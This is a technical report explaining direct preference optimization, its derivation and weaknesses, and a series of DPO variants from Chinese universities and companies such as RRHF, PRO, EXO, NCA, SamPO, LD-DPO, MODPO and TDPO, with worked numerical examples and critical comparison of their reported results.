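# Chinese variants of direct preference optimization since 2023

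## How direct preference optimization works, and what counts as a Chinese variant

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked as chosen and the worse one as rejected. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one by reducing a number called the loss, which is much like the loss of an ordinary classifier. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* in May 2023. Universities and companies in China have since published many modifications of it, most of which change a term in the original loss or some property of the pairs.

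### Training on preferences before DPO

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Pre-training on large amounts of text does not make helpful answers more likely than unhelpful ones. Before DPO, developers usually addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They then sampled pairs of answers from that model, asked people to pick the better one in each pair, and used the choices to train a reward model, a second network that outputs a single score for an answer. Finally, the language model generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), made high-scoring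 answers more likely.

The reward model used in that last stage is accurate only on texts similar to those it was trained on, and a language model that maximises the score without limit will end up producing texts where the score is wrong. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, and subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model in training, called the policy, moves away from it. PPO also uses a critic, a network that estimates how much reward to expect. GRPO, a later algorithm from DeepSeek, does not use a critic.

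In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) count four models in memory at once for this procedure and two for DPO. DPO removed the separate reward model, the critic and the generation of new answers during training, but kept the SFT stage, the preference pairs and the reference model. Lambert points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that a developer can halve the peak memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities for the whole dataset beforehand, so that the model need not stay in memory.

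### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the same goal as RLHF. For a prompt x and an answer y with reward r(x, y), the policy π should

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

where E is the average over answers that the policy itself writes, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the brake. The KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another: it is the average of log p(y) − log q(y) over texts y drawn from p. It equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. It is also asymmetric. The version above, known as reverse KL, draws texts from the policy and so penalises the policy for writing things the reference model finds improbable. Forward KL draws texts from the reference model, and penalises the policy for giving up things the reference model would have written.

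Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's answers, so they merge into one. Dividing by −β then turns the problem into a minimisation of

E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

The reward can move inside the logarithm, which puts π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) in the denominator. This product is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to 1 over all possible answers. Dividing it by their sum, Z(x), fixes that. What remains is a KL divergence between the policy and the new distribution, minus log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect. The minimum lies where the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is

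π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The best policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's is about 2.7 times what it is under the reference model.

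Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but it was hard to use, since Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of a text to the reference model's. Any language model with a reference copy has an implicit reward.

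The remaining ingredient is a model of how people choose. R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published the usual one in 1952. It gives each option a hidden score and makes the probability of choosing the first over the second depend only on the difference:

P( y₁ beats y₂ ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Now put the rearranged reward into this formula. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction cancels it. The quantity nobody could compute has gone. Writing y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one, and fitting the policy by maximum likelihood, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

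L = −log σ( β log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) )

The substitution loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of such functions contains exactly one member with the form of an implicit reward. The derivation assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. It also describes the ideal end point, whereas actual training uses a finite set of pairs and controls only the gap in implicit reward between the two answers in each pair.

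### A worked example

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −48, and β = 0.1, the default in the original paper. The table uses invented numbers to show four states of the policy.

| State of the policy | Log-probability: chosen, rejected | Implicit reward: chosen, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −50, −48 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
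| Chosen up, rejected down | −47, −55 | 0.3, −0.7 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Both down | −55, −63 | −0.5, −1.5 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Wrong order | −57, −45 | −0.7, 0.3 | −1.0 | 1.313 | 0.73 |

In the second line, the chosen answer's log-probability is 3 higher than under the reference model, which gives 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The rejected answer's is 7 lower, which gives 0.1 × (−7) = −0.7. The margin is 0.3 − (−0.7) = 1.0, σ(1.0) is 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313.

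The weight in the last column comes from the gradient of the loss, which determines how training changes the model. For each pair, the update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with both changes multiplied by β and by σ(implicit reward of the rejected answer − implicit reward of the chosen answer). In the second line that is σ(−1.0) = 0.269, so the full multiplier is 0.027. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly have less effect on it, and a pair in the wrong order by the same margin would count almost three times as much. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

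The main experiments in the original DPO paper used models of up to six billion parameters, small even by 2024 standards. When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, DPO's beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. DPO became widely used only after developers found suitable data and learned to use surprisingly low learning rates. Lambert dates this change to the chat model Zephyr-β in October 2023 and lists Llama 3 Instruct among the models that followed.

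### What a variant can change

The loss above leaves several things open, and the variants differ mainly in which of these they alter:

- The loss itself. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, for instance, drop the reference model, score an answer by its average log-probability per token, and require the chosen answer to lead by a fixed margin.
- The unit compared. DPO is response-level: it compares whole answers. Step-level methods compare or weight single steps of a chain of reasoning, and token-level methods do so for single tokens.
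- The source of the answers. They may come from people, from other models, or from the policy itself, in which case they are on-policy data. Iterative DPO runs in rounds and collects new answers from the latest model each time.
- The judge. Human raters can mark the better answer, but so can a stronger model, a reward model or an automatic check of the final result (a verifiable reward). In self-rewarding training the policy judges its own answers.
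- The kind of output. Nothing in the derivation requires text, and developers can apply the same idea to models that produce images, video or speech.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a different survey with the same main title, sorts the literature in a similar way, by data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism and model property. Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. If that is right, a variant that changes only the loss has less room to improve a model than one that changes where the preference pairs come from, and a comparison between two losses means little unless both runs use the same pairs and the same starting model.

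### The weaknesses that variants try to repair

In the third line of the table, the probability of the chosen answer falls, which is a common outcome. The policy has made that answer about 148 times less probable than it was at the start, but the loss is exactly the same as in the healthy second line because the probability of the rejected answer has fallen further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the chosen answer's probability likelihood displacement. When they trained Llama-3-8B on a single prompt to prefer the one-token answer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped at its worst from 0.99 to 0.03, on average over ten runs.

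Whether this does harm depends on where the lost probability goes. In that run it went to harmless spellings of the same word, but training other models to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the effect to pairs for which the model has similar internal representations of the two answers, and filtering out such pairs worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probability of preferred answers also falls on held-out test data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) concludes that a small gradient step raises an answer's probability if its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance implied by the current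 policy, and lowers it if the true chance falls short. Lambert regards the practical damage as poorly understood.

DPO also makes answers longer. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained on two sets of human comparisons in which the chosen answers were only about 5% and 8% longer than the rejected ones, and DPO models wrote answers twice as long on average. Bias in the data alone cannot explain an increase that large. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, also attribute it to the implicit reward, which is a sum over tokens and so has more terms for a longer answer. If every token of both answers had a log-ratio of 0.02, the implicit reward of a 300-token chosen answer would exceed that of a 100-token rejected one by 0.4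 at β = 0.1, only because it is longer.

Because DPO drops the sampling stage, it trains on answers from other models or from an earlier version of the policy, and the policy gets no feedback on what it writes now. Lambert considers this the largest of the proposed reasons why reinforcement learning may reach higher peak performance than DPO. The evidence is mixed. Around late 2024, the best practice was to include some answers from the model being trained. In 2025, the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, independently took all their chosen answers from a large Qwen model and all their rejected ones from a very small Qwen model, on the theory that the contrast within a pair matters more than which model wrote the answers.

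Finally, DPO rewards or penalizes an answer as a whole. If a mathematical solution goes wrong at its eighth step, the update also lowers the probability of the seven correct steps. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason DPO does well on chat benchmarks but helps little with long mathematical reasoning.

### Which variants are Chinese

A Chinese variant is a modification of DPO whose lead institution is in mainland China or Hong Kong, regardless of its authors' nationality. The lead institution is normally the one listed for the first author on the paper's first page. Most papers are easy to classify this way, though several well-known ones are difficult.

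The token-level method TDPO, introduced in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), counts as a Chinese variant because the work was led from Beijing. Four of the paper's six authors, including the first, work at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two are at Microsoft Research and University College London, and the London author is co-corresponding author with a colleague from the Academy.

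SimPO does not qualify because the work took place in the United States, even though some of its authors studied in China. Its authors work at the University of Virginia and Princeton University, and the first page lists no Chinese institution. Danqi Chen, the senior author, was born in Changsha and studied at Tsinghua University. Mengzhou Xia, one of the two first authors, has a bachelor's degree from Fudan University, according to the MIT EECS Rising Stars profile *Mengzhou Xia*.

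Full-Step-DPO counts as Singaporean because all its authors are at Nanyang Technological University, Shopee or SEA Group. This report therefore excludes it, even though two of the four models it trains are Chinese, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Variants from Hong Kong groups are included, although the city runs its universities under a system separate from the mainland's.

SamPO, which Lu and colleagues propose to counter growing length, is the only case here that the definition does not settle. Its first author lists the University of Warwick first and Tencent second, a second author who contributed equally is at King's College London, and five of the seven authors have a Tencent affiliation. It is best treated as a joint British and Chinese variant, since the first-listed affiliation is British but most of the authors are affiliated with a Chinese company.

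A looser rule requiring only one author at a Chinese institution would clearly include SamPO. It would also include work with an author list like that of the survey by Liu and colleagues, which Nanyang led and Alibaba partly funded, with co-authors from Zhejiang University, Tsinghua and Alibaba. It would still exclude SimPO and Full-Step-DPO. Including SimPO would require classifying authors by birthplace or schooling, which first pages do not record, and the resulting list would reflect the migration of researchers more than research in China.

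Stricter rules would exclude different papers. A mainland-only rule would exclude every variant led by a Hong Kong university, even those written with mainland partners. A rule that every author must work at a Chinese institution would exclude TDPO and any other paper with even one co-author in London or Seattle.

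## Variants that change the loss on whole answers

Changing the loss is the easiest way to alter DPO, because the preference pairs stay the same and the new formula often needs only a few lines of code. Chinese groups have proposed many such losses, and the earliest closely related loss is slightly older than DPO.

### RRHF and PRO: ranking several answers

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, published their method in April 2023, a month before DPO. They worked at Alibaba's DAMO Academy and Tsinghua University, and their complaint was about PPO, with its four models and many settings to tune. RRHF collects several answers to each prompt from the model itself, from other models or from people. A reward model or human labels then put the answers in order. The model in training gives each answer a score of its own:

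s(y) = (1/|y|) · Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

An answer's score is its average log-probability per token, where |y| is the number of tokens. For every pair in which the worse answer scores higher, the loss adds the difference between their scores. It also includes an SFT term on the best answer.

The central idea of both RRHF and DPO is to score answers with the language model's own probabilities, which removes the need for a critic and reinforcement learning. Unlike DPO, RRHF has no reference model, and its ranking term drops to zero once the answers are in the right order. It also divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length. If a 25-token answer has a log-probability of −50 and a 16-token answer has −48, the sums favour the shorter answer, but the averages, −2 and −3, favour the longer one. SimPO later used the same average.

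Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), about 170,000 conversations in which people chose between two answers. Starting from Alpaca-7B, RRHF matched PPO's average reward of −1.03, and reached −0.96 with another way of sampling answers. The reward model used to score these results had also ranked the training answers. Human raters preferred RRHF in 27 comparisons and PPO in 25, with 48 ties. The lack of a reference model may also be a drawback. When training started from the plain LLaMA model, perplexity (a measure of how improbable the output is under another language model) rose from 20.8 to 67.1, compared with 42.5 under PPO.

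PRO followed in June 2023, from Peking University and Alibaba. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, objected that existing methods cut a ranking of several answers into pairs and lose the overall order. For answers y₁ to y_n, ranked from best to worst, their loss is

L = −Σ_{k=1}^{n−1} log( exp(s(y_k)) / Σ_{i=k}^{n} exp(s(y_i)) )

plus an SFT term on the best answer. The score s is the same average as in RRHF. The model must pick the best answer from the full list, then the second best from what remains, and so on. If a reward model is available, PRO can also penalise a much worse answer more heavily than a slightly worse one, which the survey by Liu, Fang and colleagues credits with stabilising training.

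With LLaMA-7B and two answers per prompt from HH, PRO's average reward was 55.4, against 52.8 for DPO and 52.3 for RRHF. When Song and colleagues added a third answer from Alpaca, DPO scored slightly higher than PRO, 59.3 to 58.7. When the third answer came from ChatGPT instead, PRO scored higher, 68.0 to 64.1. Replacing Alpaca's answer with ChatGPT's raised PRO's reward by 9 points, more than twice its largest lead over DPO, so the data mattered more than the loss. DPO also does not have to split rankings into pairs, since Rafailov and colleagues had already derived a version for full rankings.

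### EXO: which way the KL divergence points

The derivation of DPO shows that the goal behind both RLHF and DPO is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π\*), between the policy π and the best policy π\*. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), at Tsinghua and the Beijing company Zhipu AI, argue in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that DPO in practice minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(π\* ‖ π).

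The two versions have the same minimum if the policy can represent π\* exactly, but a real language model cannot. Forward KL heavily penalizes the policy for giving low probability to anything π\* would write, so the policy spreads its probability widely, including over mediocre texts that lie between the good ones. Reverse KL lets the policy concentrate on one group of good texts and give the others little probability.

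EXO (efficient exact optimisation) restores the reverse direction. For one preference pair, let p = σ(m), where m is the chosen answer's lead in implicit reward. This is the probability that the model assigns to the human choice. The label gives that choice a probability of 1 − ε, with a small ε to avoid infinite values. The loss is

L_EXO = p · log( p/(1 − ε) ) + (1 − p) · log( (1 − p)/ε )

Swapping the two distributions and letting ε go to zero gives −log p, the DPO loss.

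Ji and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open research model, on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 preferred EXO's summaries to the dataset's chosen ones 55% of the time, and DPO's 30.5% of the time. On HH the figures were 51% and 37%. In a larger test with ChatGLM2-6B and answers scored by a reward model, EXO beat its closest competitor by 10 points when GPT-4 judged and by 5 when people did.

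The theory fits the experiments on human pairs only loosely. Ji and colleagues prove their result for an unlimited number of answers per prompt, all sampled from the SFT model, whereas a preference pair has two. With two answers and the same ε, both directions reach their minimum at p = 1 − ε, but they weight pairs differently during training. EXO's update contains the factor p(1 − p), which is close to zero for a pair that the model ranks very wrongly, while DPO gives such a pair almost its full weight. Some of EXO's gain may therefore come from ignoring doubtful pairs. The DPO baseline also looks weak, because Rafailov and colleagues reported a win rate of about 61% against human-written summaries, though with a larger model and different comparison texts.

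### NCA: raising the chosen answer itself

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, also from Tsinghua, regard the falling probability of chosen answers as the reason DPO does badly on mathematics and code, where the chosen answer is often simply the correct one. Their loss, NCA, comes from a different classification task. Instead of asking which of two answers is better, it asks of a single answer whether it came from the best policy or from the reference model. With r_c and r_r for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, the version for preference pairs is

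L_NCA = −log σ(r_c) − ½ log σ(−r_c) − ½ log σ(−r_r)

The first term raises the probability of the chosen answer, and the other two lower the probabilities of both answers. For the chosen answer, these effects cancel at r_c = log 2, or about 0.69. At β = 0.1, the chosen answer is then roughly a thousand times as probable as under the reference model. Nothing offsets the decrease for the rejected answer, so its probability keeps falling.

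In the earlier worked example, DPO's loss was the same whether the chosen answer became more likely or both answers became less likely. NCA's loss is 1.18 in the first case, which is the desired one, and 1.31 in the second.

Chen and colleagues compared the two losses on UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for reasoning tasks. The table gives averages over eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics.

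| Starting model | After SFT | After DPO | After NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

For the larger model, NCA mostly avoids the damage DPO does, but it improves on the SFT model by only 1.6 points. On the coding test HumanEval, the 7B model's score fell slightly under NCA, from 28.1 to 26.8, and rose to 31.7 under DPO. The tests also omit an obvious rival, DPO with an added SFT term, which also raises the probability of the chosen answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that DPO may suit general instruction-following better, because the chosen answer there is only the better of two, not an ideal answer. TRL, an open library for this kind of training, offers both EXO and NCA.

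*DPO-Shift*, a 2025 loss from a group led at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, addresses the same problem with a smaller change. It multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor below 1, so that pushing the rejected answer down reduces the loss less. With a factor of 0.5, the loss in the worked example is 0.42 in the healthy case and 0.58 when both answers fall. The method also narrows the gap between the two answers, so the developer has to choose how much of that gap to give up to keep the preferred answer from falling.

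### β-DPO and Dr. DPO: pairs of uneven quality

DPO uses one β for every pair. Two papers from July 2024, by largely the same authors at the University of Science and Technology of China and Alibaba, start from the fact that some pairs are more useful or reliable than others.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, trained Pythia-1.4B on HH pairs whose two answers were close in quality, and raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected answers with much worse ones, a higher β helped. They concluded that close pairs justify bold updates and that easy pairs call for caution. Their method sets β afresh for each batch:

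β_batch = β₀ · [ 1 + α · (M − M₀) ]

M is the batch's average gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected answers. M₀ is a running average of M over past batches, and α controls how much β changes when M differs from M₀. If β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.6 and M is 0.5 above M₀, β rises to 0.13. The method also drops a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs with an unusually large or small gap.

On HH, the win rate of Pythia-2.8B against the dataset's chosen answers rose from 51.5% to 57.1%. Wu and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long answers, rose from 40.4% to 43.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For Mistral-7B-Instruct it rose from 21.0% to 23.6%, but the uncorrected rate fell from 21.6% to 20.4%.

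The reason a per-batch β helps so much is not obvious, because the average of 64 randomly drawn pairs varies only about an eighth as much as single pairs do, so β should hardly change. Yet setting β for each pair made results much worse in the hardest test, with a win rate of 16.8%, against 29.2% for plain DPO and 34.9% for the batch version. The filter accounts for part of the gain, and for most of it on the smallest model. M is computed from the model being trained, so it doesn't distinguish hard pairs from mislabeled ones.

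Wrong labels are the subject of the other paper. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, found that DPO tolerates a poor SFT model if β is low enough, but that no β they tried made up for swapped labels. Their loss, Dr. DPO, is

L = −β′ · log( average of exp(h/β′) )

where h = log σ(m) is the DPO loss with its sign reversed. At the default β′ = 1, exp(h) is just the probability that the model assigns to the label. DPO averages the logarithms of these probabilities, whereas Dr. DPO takes the logarithm of their average, so one very improbable label can no longer dominate. In the worked example, DPO gave a pair in the wrong order a weight of 0.73 and a pair in the right order 0.27. Dr. DPO multiplies each weight by a number proportional to σ(m), which is 0.27 for the first pair and 0.73 for the second, so the two count equally.

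The Dr. DPO paper reports an experiment in which Pythia-2.8B was trained on HH pairs with 40% of the labels swapped. The model's accuracy at telling chosen from rejected answers was 58.8% with Dr. DPO and 55.2% with DPO. With the original labels, Dr. DPO still led by 66.2% to 63.6%, perhaps because HH already contains some wrong labels. The win rates are harder to believe, because Dr. DPO scored 56.7% with the original labels and 61.7% with 40% of them swapped, and corrupting the data should not improve a model. This suggests that such win rates can shift by five points for reasons unrelated to the method.

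Dr. DPO also has a weakness. It gives less weight to pairs that look improbable, which can happen because the label is wrong or because the model is. The test included only randomly swapped labels, which are easier to handle than the systematic mistakes real annotators make. The name (from "distributionally robustifying") is misleading too, because robust optimisation normally prepares for the worst case by giving more weight to the examples with the highest loss, while Dr. DPO gives them less. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), led from Texas A&M University and so not a Chinese variant, applies the worst-case approach to a different problem, that of users whose preferences differ from those of the people who labelled the data.

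### SamPO and LD-DPO: answers that grow too long

SamPO, the joint British and Chinese variant, samples tokens to remove the effect of answer length on the implicit reward. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, it picks 100 tokens at random from the chosen answer and computes each reward from 100 tokens.

Lu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that length itself distorts training. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, only on pairs whose chosen answer was the shorter one. DPO lowered its average on five benchmarks from 49.7 to 40.6 and its score for following precise instructions to 6%, while SamPO left the average at 49.7. In a separate test, annotators judged 72.0% of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers acceptable after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO.

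LD-DPO keeps every token but gives less weight to those beyond the length of the shorter answer. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan, introduced it in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. The method multiplies the log-probability of each extra token by a number α between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, a 300-token answer led a 100-token one by 0.4 only because it was longer. With α = 0.5 the lead falls to 0.2, and with α = 0 it disappears.

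On AlpacaEval 2, LD-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from DPO's 40.2% to 44.0% and cut the average answer from 393 tokens to 308. It had the best win rate in all six set-ups (three models, with and without prior chat training). But the best α varied between models and was chosen by trying ten values, whereas the paper lists a single setting for each rival method.

The theoretical argument for LD-DPO is weaker than its results. Liu and colleagues differentiate the loss with respect to each answer's probability and find a larger slope for the less probable answer, which is usually the longer one. But training adjusts the model's weights, and the probability cancels in the gradient with respect to those weights, so DPO multiplies the log-probability gradients of both answers by the same factor. The length effect must come from the greater number of tokens summed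 in the longer answer's log-probability, as Lu and colleagues had argued.

The two papers also report different results for SamPO. Both groups trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a large set of answers that GPT-4 rated, and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2. Lu and colleagues found a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% for SamPO and 23.2% for DPO, whereas Liu and colleagues found 40.8% and 40.2%. SamPO's lead over DPO fell from 8.8 points to 0.6 when a rival group ran the comparison, though differences in the judge and the training settings may explain the drop.

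### MODPO and the place of safety

Most of these methods are meant to improve chat answers, and NCA is also meant to improve mathematics and code. Several papers train on HH, which covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, but report one overall win rate. EXO's dialogue test used only the helpfulness part. For PRO, Song and colleagues scored the parts separately. With two answers per prompt, PRO scored 63.0 to DPO's 54.4 on harmlessness, but 48.5 to DPO's 50.1 on the main helpfulness set. They think harmlessness is easier to learn because it depends largely on tone and politeness.

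A single label per pair cannot show when helpfulness and safety conflict. For example, the more helpful answer to a question about poisons may be the more dangerous one. Peking University's BeaverTails (July 2023) and SafeRLHF datasets therefore record separately which answer is more helpful and which is safer. BeaverTails also has safety labels for more than 330,000 question-and-answer pairs. The university's Safe RLHF method used such data for reinforcement learning, with one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm.

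MODPO (multi-objective DPO), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, brought separate aims into DPO in October 2023. A developer first trains an ordinary reward model R for one aim, say harmlessness, and chooses a weight w for helpfulness. The best policy for the weighted sum of the two rewards has an implicit reward equal to that sum, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Solving for helpfulness and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for the helpfulness pairs:

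L = −log σ( (1/w) · [ r_c − r_r − (1 − w) · (R_c − R_r) ] )

With w = 1, this loss is the same as DPO's. At the start of training, the policy still matches the reference model, so r_c and r_r are both zero. With w = 0.5, the loss is then 1.313 if the more helpful answer is also safer by 1 point, and 0.313 if it is less safe by 1 point. The update is much weaker in the second case.

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) presents MODPO as equivalent in theory to reinforcement learning with several rewards, and more efficient in practice. The experiments compare the trade-offs reached by models trained at different weights, using BeaverTails for safety. Most cover two aims and one covers three, but none includes long conversations or mathematics. MODPO is less simple than DPO, since it needs a reward model for each additional aim and a new training run for each weighting. One objection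 to using a weighted sum for safety is that enough helpfulness can outweigh any amount of harm. Safe RLHF instead limits expected harm and maximises helpfulness within that limit.

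## Token-level variants

Losses on whole answers weight every token equally, except in SamPO and LD-DPO, which discount some tokens to offset the effect of length. A label on a pair of 300-token answers doesn't show which words made one better. Token-level variants try to recover that information by assigning each token its own share of the credit or blame.

There is some evidence that tokens contribute very unequally to the reward. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, used GPT-4 to score individual tokens in instruction-following data. By these estimates, the top 35.6% of tokens in the chosen answers accounted for 80% of the reward. The group's own method, SePO, trains on just 30% of the tokens. The work was led from the University of Manchester, so SePO is not a Chinese variant.

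Chinese groups have used token-level credit in three ways. TDPO measures and constrains how far the policy moves from the reference model at each token. TIS-DPO and TGDPO give some tokens more weight than others in the loss. RTO and PRIME use DPO's log-ratio for a single token, log(π/π_ref), as that token's reward in reinforcement learning.

### TDPO: a constraint at every token

Zeng and colleagues published TDPO in April 2024. They replace DPO's goal for whole answers with one for each position. Let s be the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and z a candidate for the next token. Q(s, z) is the total reward to expect if z comes next and the reference model writes the rest. V(s) is the average of Q(s, z) over the tokens the reference model might choose. The advantage, A(s, z) = Q(s, z) − V(s), is how much better z is than that average. At every s, the policy should

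maximise E[ A(s, z) ] − β · KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s) )

where E is the average over the policy's own choices of z. This has the same form as the goal for whole answers, so it has the same kind of solution. Solving for Q gives

Q(s, z) = β log( π\*(z|s) / π_ref(z|s) ) + β log Z(s)

In DPO, the normalising term Z cancels because both answers share the prompt. At the token level, Z depends on the state s, which is the same for both answers only up to the first token where they differ. After that, each answer has its own series of Z terms, and subtracting one series from the other leaves a remainder that nobody can compute.

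The advantage function solves this problem. For a given s, log Z(s) is the same whatever z is, so it appears both in Q(s, z) and in the average V(s), and the subtraction removes it before the two answers are ever compared. The result is

A(s, z) = β log( π\*(z|s) / π_ref(z|s) ) + β · KL( π_ref(·|s) ‖ π\*(·|s) )

The second term is a forward KL divergence. It appears because V(s) contains the average log-ratio over the reference model's tokens, which is the negative of that divergence.

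Zeng and colleagues also assume that an answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. The reward then equals V(prompt) plus the sum of the advantages, and V(prompt) is the same for both answers, so the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the advantages. Let m be DPO's margin, the chosen answer's lead in implicit reward. Let D(y) be the sum of KL(π_ref ‖ π) over all positions in answer y, which the paper calls the sequential KL divergence. The first version of the loss is

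L_TDPO1 = −log σ( m − β · [ D(y_r) − D(y_c) ] )

DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of the tokens in the two answers, while TDPO's divergence term D depends on the whole vocabulary at every position. D is large where the policy assigns low probability to tokens that the reference model would be likely to write. TDPO therefore needs the reference model's full distribution at every position, so one precomputed log-probability per answer is no longer enough.

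The second version has two changes that do not come from the derivation. TDPO1's loss falls when D(y_r) shrinks, but also when D(y_c) grows, so training pushes the policy away from the reference model along the chosen answer. Zeng and colleagues preferred stable training to fast training, and wrote

L_TDPO2 = −log σ( m − α · β · [ D(y_r) − sg( D(y_c) ) ] )

Here sg is a stop-gradient, which treats D(y_c) as a constant when computing gradients. The factor α scales the whole correction. The derivation implies α = 1 and no stop-gradient, so the theory behind TDPO1 does not carry over to TDPO2.

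To see how large these terms are, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 at every position. The chosen answer is "a a", the rejected one is "b b", and β is 1 to keep the numbers readable.

| Position | Policy's probability of a, b | KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Second token, after a | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.02 |
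| Second token, after b | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.22 |

The chosen answer's log-ratios are log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 at both positions, or 0.36 in total. The rejected answer's are log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, or −1.14 in total. DPO's margin is therefore 1.50 and its loss 0.20. D is 0.04 for the chosen answer and 0.24 for the rejected one, so TDPO1's margin is 1.50 − 0.20 = 1.30 and its loss 0.24. With α = 0.5, TDPO2's margin is 1.40 and its loss 0.22. The first position has no effect on the correction because both answers share it, so the correction comes from the second position, where the policy has drifted much further after b than after a.

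In the first test, GPT-2 Large continued IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. For a given distance from the reference model, both versions of TDPO earned more reward than DPO, and TDPO2 did best. Higher values of α made the reward hard to improve, and Zeng and colleagues used 0.5 from then on. They next trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH dialogues and measured diversity as the entropy of 25 sampled answers. The table includes f-DPO, an older method that replaces DPO's reverse KL divergence, here with forward KL.

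| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO, forward KL | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33 | 4.915 |

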